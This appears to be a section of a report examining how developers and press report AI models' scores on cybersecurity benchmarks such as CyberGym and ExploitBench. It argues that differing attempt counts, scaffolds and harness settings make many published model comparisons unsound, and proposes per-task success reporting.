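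### CyberGym: large enough to beat luck, but not the harness

*CyberGym*, by Wang, Shi and colleagues, has 1,507 tasks built from flaws in 188 real software projects. With that many tasks, luck affects scores much less than on a small benchmark. The public leaderboard lists each entry's number of trials, which most leaderboards don't. But an entry gets credit for a task if any trial succeeds, so an agent with 30 trials can rank above a better agent with one.

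Developers now use CyberGym widely. Anthropic and OpenAI both report it, and SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* has a section on it (SpaceXAI is the former xAI). The scores depend heavily on the setup, as three models show:

| Model | Score | Setup |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with thinking | 22.0% | 300 tasks, about $2 per task |
| GPT-5, high effort | 39.4% | OpenHands scaffold |
| GPT-5, medium effort | 60.2% | SageAgent scaffold |
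| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 28.9% | one attempt, $2 limit |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 66.7% | 30 attempts, no cost limit |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 66.6% | Anthropic's original harness settings |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.8% | Anthropic's revised harness settings |

The second and third GPT-5 scores come from Wizwand's *Security Analysis on CyberGym*, a page that collects results from papers, and those two runs may differ in more than the scaffold. The Opus 4.6 rows better isolate the effect of the harness, because Anthropic attributes the 7-point increase between them to updated harness parameters that draw out more of the model's ability.

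Tech Jacks Solutions' *CyberGym Benchmark* (2026) put Mythos Preview's 83.1% and GPT-5's 22.0% in one chart and described the first as roughly 3.8 times the second, though it included a warning that the two aren't directly comparable. The $2 limit and the scaffold matter far more than the 300-task subset. If the 300 tasks were a random sample, GPT-5's score would usually land within about 2 points of its score on all 1,507. Mythos Preview's score is 1.4 times GPT-5's best score in the table, so the 3.8 ratio isn't reliable. The ranking still looks safe, since the gap to that best score is 23 points and extra attempts on GPT-5's side would only mean that its single-attempt score was lower.

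### Did GPT-5.5-Cyber beat Mythos?

In June 2026, OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) announced that GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.5 for vetted security professionals, scored 85.6% on CyberGym, up from 81.8% for GPT-5.5. OpenAI called this the highest score it had measured from a single model. The text of the announcement gave neither the number of attempts nor the scaffold. The Decoder's *OpenAI says new GPT-5.5-Cyber outperforms Anthropic's Mythos on cybersecurity benchmark* compared the 85.6% with 83.8% for Mythos 5.

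The results don't support that comparison. The gap is 1.8 points, and the difference between two single runs could have a standard deviation as high as 1.3 points from chance alone. Changing the harness settings moved Opus 4.6's score by four times the gap. The number of attempts could matter even more, because a model with a pass@2 of 85.6% might have a pass@1 as low as 62%. OpenAI may well have used a single attempt, but readers can't tell.

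Epoch AI found that about 5% of the flaws have descriptions too vague to identify the right bug, and suspects that the benchmark is essentially saturated. If so, a 2-point difference has little to do with hacking ability.

Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026) made the softer claim that OpenAI's model "rivals" Mythos. That is fair for CyberGym, but CyberGym tests whether a model can reproduce a known flaw, and Epoch AI found that Mythos Preview's clearest lead was in turning flaws into working exploits. Axios also called CyberGym an internal benchmark, although researchers at Berkeley created it.

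The Decoder's table also mislabels a row, giving 73.1% to "Claude Opus 4", a model from May 2025. The figure belongs to Opus 4.7, as SoftwareReviews' *GPT-5.5-Cyber* confirms in its account of a chart that OpenAI published in May 2026. The error attributes the score to a model about a year older. Tech Jacks Solutions made a similar mistake, giving Opus 4.6's 67% to Opus 4.8.

OpenAI's May chart showed GPT-5.5 at 81.8% and Opus 4.7 at 73.1%. The gap of nearly 9 points is far too large to be chance, but it isn't much larger than the harness effect, and Anthropic had experimented with reducing Opus 4.7's cyber abilities in training. GPT-5.5 was probably better at the test, but the chart is weak evidence about the two companies, since Anthropic already had a stronger model that it had released only to selected partners.

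AI Era's *CyberGym Benchmark* lists Microsoft's MDASH with the highest score, 88.45%, which is 5 points above Mythos Preview, and treats the difference as a measurement of what a harness adds to a model. The difference could measure that only if both systems used the same model, but MDASH combines several models with specialized agents and a debate stage. One MDASH run therefore contains many attempts by different models, which makes its score more comparable to Anthropic's "pass@120" for four pooled Claude models than to any developer's pass@1.

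### Exploit tests: one benchmark, several implementations

ExploitGym tests whether models can write working exploits for known flaws. Doroshenko's digest of benchmark results lists Mythos Preview first among seven models, with 157 successful exploits. Epoch AI says the test has 898 flaws, so 157 is 17.5%. In its June announcement, OpenAI reported 25.95% for GPT-5.5, which matches 233 of 898.

On those figures, GPT-5.5 was well ahead of Mythos Preview. Epoch AI combined the public evidence and concluded that Mythos Preview was ahead, with ExploitGym and ExploitBench among the tests that showed the gap. At least one of these results depends partly on the setup. OpenAI could have allowed more attempts, longer runs or better tools. Its whole number of solves is consistent with either making one attempt at each flaw or counting every flaw solved at least once. ExploitGym alone therefore can't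 establish which model is ahead. Per-task counts would show whether the number of attempts caused the difference, but not whether the harness did.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), by August 2026 OpenAI was running both tests on its own implementations, in isolated environments with monitoring for misbehaviour. Safety is a good reason to depart from the public harness, but doing so makes OpenAI's scores harder to compare with other companies' scores. The post also shows that run length affects scores. On ExploitBench, GPT-5.6 Sol beat the specialized GPT-5.6-Cyber with the standard limit of 300 turns, and the gap narrowed when OpenAI allowed 600.

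ExploitBench is the best example of a comparison that could be recovered. Anthropic ran three trials on each of the 41 flaws and gave the results and transcripts to the ExploitBench team, which verified them, according to Anthropic's post on exploit evaluations. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra five attempts and counted every checkpoint it reached in any of them. A model that reaches a checkpoint in a fifth of its attempts gets credit for it about 49% of the time with three attempts and 67% with five. With a record of the checkpoints reached in each attempt, anyone could recompute OpenAI's score for three attempts, which would leave only the difference in implementation.

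### Capture-the-flag percentages from 2025

The developers' main hacking results from spring and summer 2025 look as if they belong in one chart:

| Model | Test | Published score | Possible pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | OpenAI's professional challenges | 59% at pass@12 | 7% to 59% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 39 Cybench challenges | 56% at pass@30 | 3% to 56% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12 hard key-skills challenges | 50%, with 30 to 50 attempts at each | 1% to 50% |

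The last column uses the limits on pass@1 derived earlier. A rival's single-attempt score on the same challenges would have to be above 59% to show that the rival was better than o3, or below about 7% to show that it was worse. OpenAI could replace these limits with a single figure by releasing how many of the 16 attempts succeeded at each challenge.

That would settle comparisons on OpenAI's challenges, but not the other two rows. Claude and Gemini attempted different challenges, and success counts can't convert a score on one set into a score on another. Someone would have to run all three models on the same tasks. The published scores therefore don't support a ranking of the models, and o3's 59% can't even be compared with OpenAI's later results. Epoch AI splits the OpenAI series into an "original" setup, used up to o3, and a "refactored" one from GPT-5 onwards, which supports the view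 that GPT-5's puzzling 27% came from a changed test.

The results for o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro aren't directly comparable, even though the company now called Irregular supplied challenges for both. o3 solved none of the 4 hard challenges in its set, and Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 6 of the 12 hard challenges in its set. The sets differed in size, and Gemini had 30 to 50 attempts at each challenge, while Irregular gave no attempt count for o3.

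### When one tester covers several developers

CyScenarioBench, Irregular's set of long scenarios, allows a much fairer comparison. Epoch AI confirmed with Irregular that the scores from different companies were comparable. Each score is an average over attempts, so running a model more often doesn't raise it. Epoch AI lists Anthropic's Mythos 5 at 36.7%, Mythos Preview at 29.2% and Opus 4.8 at 16.6%. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 11%, GPT-5.6 Sol 28% and GPT-6 Astra 59%.

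Sol and Mythos Preview are effectively tied. Astra leads Mythos 5 by 22 points, which would be hard to explain by chance unless Irregular ran each scenario only a few times. Astra's score covers ten scenarios and the earlier OpenAI scores cover 11, but Astra would still score about 54% if it failed the missing one completely. These comparisons assume that Irregular kept its method, because Epoch AI's confirmation predates Sol and Astra. Google's Gemini 3 Pro is listed at 0% on a set of 13 multi-stage challenges, so its task list was probably different.

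Epoch AI's broader index combines about 15 tests and mixes pass@1, pass@8, pass@12 and pass@16. The mixing does limited harm because a pass@12 test that only OpenAI's models took is used to compare those models with each other, while comparisons between companies rely on the tests they share. The weak points are in those shared tests. Epoch AI treats CyberGym as a pass@1 test but takes most of the values from a leaderboard that accepts any number of trials, and it added GPT-5.5-Cyber's score from OpenAI's announcement. Its conclusion that Mythos Preview was better than GPT-5.5 at developing exploits is reasonably well supported and doesn't rely on CyberGym, which it considered saturated. Its estimate that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend is much less certain, with a range of 3 to 13 months.

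The UK institute gives the models it compares the same number of attempts, but that number can still be too small to support a comparison. The Axios headline *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) was based mainly on GPT-5.5 finishing the institute's simulated network attack in 2 of 10 runs, against 3 of 10 for Mythos Preview. Ten runs each are too few to show whether the two models are close. More detail about these runs wouldn't be enough to support the headline without additional runs.

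The UK government's AISI says its *Frontier AI Trends Report* is meant to show trends, "not benchmark or compare specific models or developers". The institute repeats each task ten times per model by default and draws its trend lines through the best results so far, regardless of developer.

Independent leaderboards are meant to rank models. Vals AI's *CyberBench v1.1* (2026), not the similarly named Cybench, tests models on finding and patching security bugs and lists the cost beside each score. In November 2026, Meta's Wonder ranked first with 80.36% at $3.66 per test, while MiMo V2.6 Flash scored 75.36% at 5 cents. Wonder scored 5 points higher at about 73 times the price. A defender with many bugs to check could easily be better off using the cheaper model with retries.

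### What a card would have to print

Five things would be enough to sort nearly all of these comparisons.

| Item | What it allows |
|---|---|
| Attempts at each task | shows how much retries could have raised the score |
| Successes at each task | lets anyone calculate pass@k for every k up to the number of attempts |
| Estimator | explains how the headline figure follows from the counts |
| Scaffold, with turn, token and cost limits | separates the model's ability from the help it had |
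| Task list | lets readers compare models on the tasks they share |

The number of successes on each task is the most important figure for a developer to publish. With it, readers can recover pass@1, compute error margins, and restrict the score to tasks that another developer also ran. For private challenges, code names would be enough if they stayed the same from card to card. A developer should also state the model version and whether safeguards were on, since both have changed scores by more than the attempt count did in some cards.

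Reporting these details takes little space. In 2024 the US institute fitted success rates for five models on all 40 Cybench challenges into one table. Terminal-Bench, a public test of command-line work outside the dangerous capability field, routinely reports such details. Its leaderboard is based on five attempts per task and lists the scaffold and error margins. Its results page for GPT-5.5 gives the number of attempts and successes for every task, such as 3 of 5 on one and 1 of 5 on another.

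Naming the scaffold behind each score makes it easier to compare GPT-5.5 with Anthropic's Fable 5. In their own companies' coding tools, GPT-5.5 scored 83.4% and Fable 5 scored 83.1%. In a scaffold that Terminal-Bench supplies, Fable 5 led by 80.4% to 78.2%. A table of only the best scores would have shown GPT-5.5 ahead, but both gaps are within the error margins, which suggests the models were about equal at this kind of work.

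Anthropic already gives details of how it ran some tests. The footnotes to its Opus 4.7 launch page list the harness, computing resources and five attempts per task for Terminal-Bench, but only the updated settings for CyberGym.

### Proposals for common reporting, and what they would cost

Bjarnason and colleagues recommend that testers estimate pass@1 from several runs of each task and calculate in advance how many runs they need to detect the difference they care about. They also recommend reporting pass@k together with pass^k, so that readers see both the optimistic and the pessimistic case, and complain that papers too rarely give the number of runs. Their recommendations are for software agents but apply directly to dangerous capability tests. In biology, the STREAM checklist already includes the number of runs and a measure of uncertainty.

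Other proposals would change who does the measuring. *GPT-5.5-Cyber gets a real benchmark* (Song, 2026), by a co-author of CyberGym, congratulated OpenAI on its CyberGym score and presented the benchmark as part of a new Frontier AI Cybersecurity Observatory for reproducible evaluations and continuous public measurement. Such an observatory could set the same scaffold and number of trials for everyone, which no company can do alone. The US and UK institutes suggested choosing attempt counts and run lengths more systematically, backed by cost comparisons.

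The developers have offered little direct reply. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges a related problem, that subjective terms in the companies' thresholds, such as "significant" uplift, may make it harder to establish comparable safety benchmarks. It suggests working towards a consensus on what "significant" means. A shared definition would help with decisions, but two companies could adopt it and still report different measures, one pass@1 and the other pass@30.

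The most obvious objection to repeated attempts is cost. Anthropic conceded in October 2025 that running evaluations many times is "computationally expensive for a large set of evaluation tasks", though it argued for doing so anyway. At its price of about $45 for 30 attempts at one CyberGym task, pass@30 on all 1,507 tasks would cost about $68,000 per model. For a single long cyber range, distinguishing a 30% success rate from a 60% one takes about 40 runs, which would cost about $17,000 at the UK institute's median of $429 per solution for GPT-6 Astra.

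Those sums are small compared with the cost of training a frontier model, but they add up over dozens of tests and several versions of each model, and developers have little time before a release. Cost and time are fair reasons to use fewer attempts on the longest tasks, but they don't explain why a developer that has already run 16 or 30 attempts publishes only one percentage. If companies agreed to report results at a small common k, say five attempts for long tasks, those with more data could still publish results at larger k as well.
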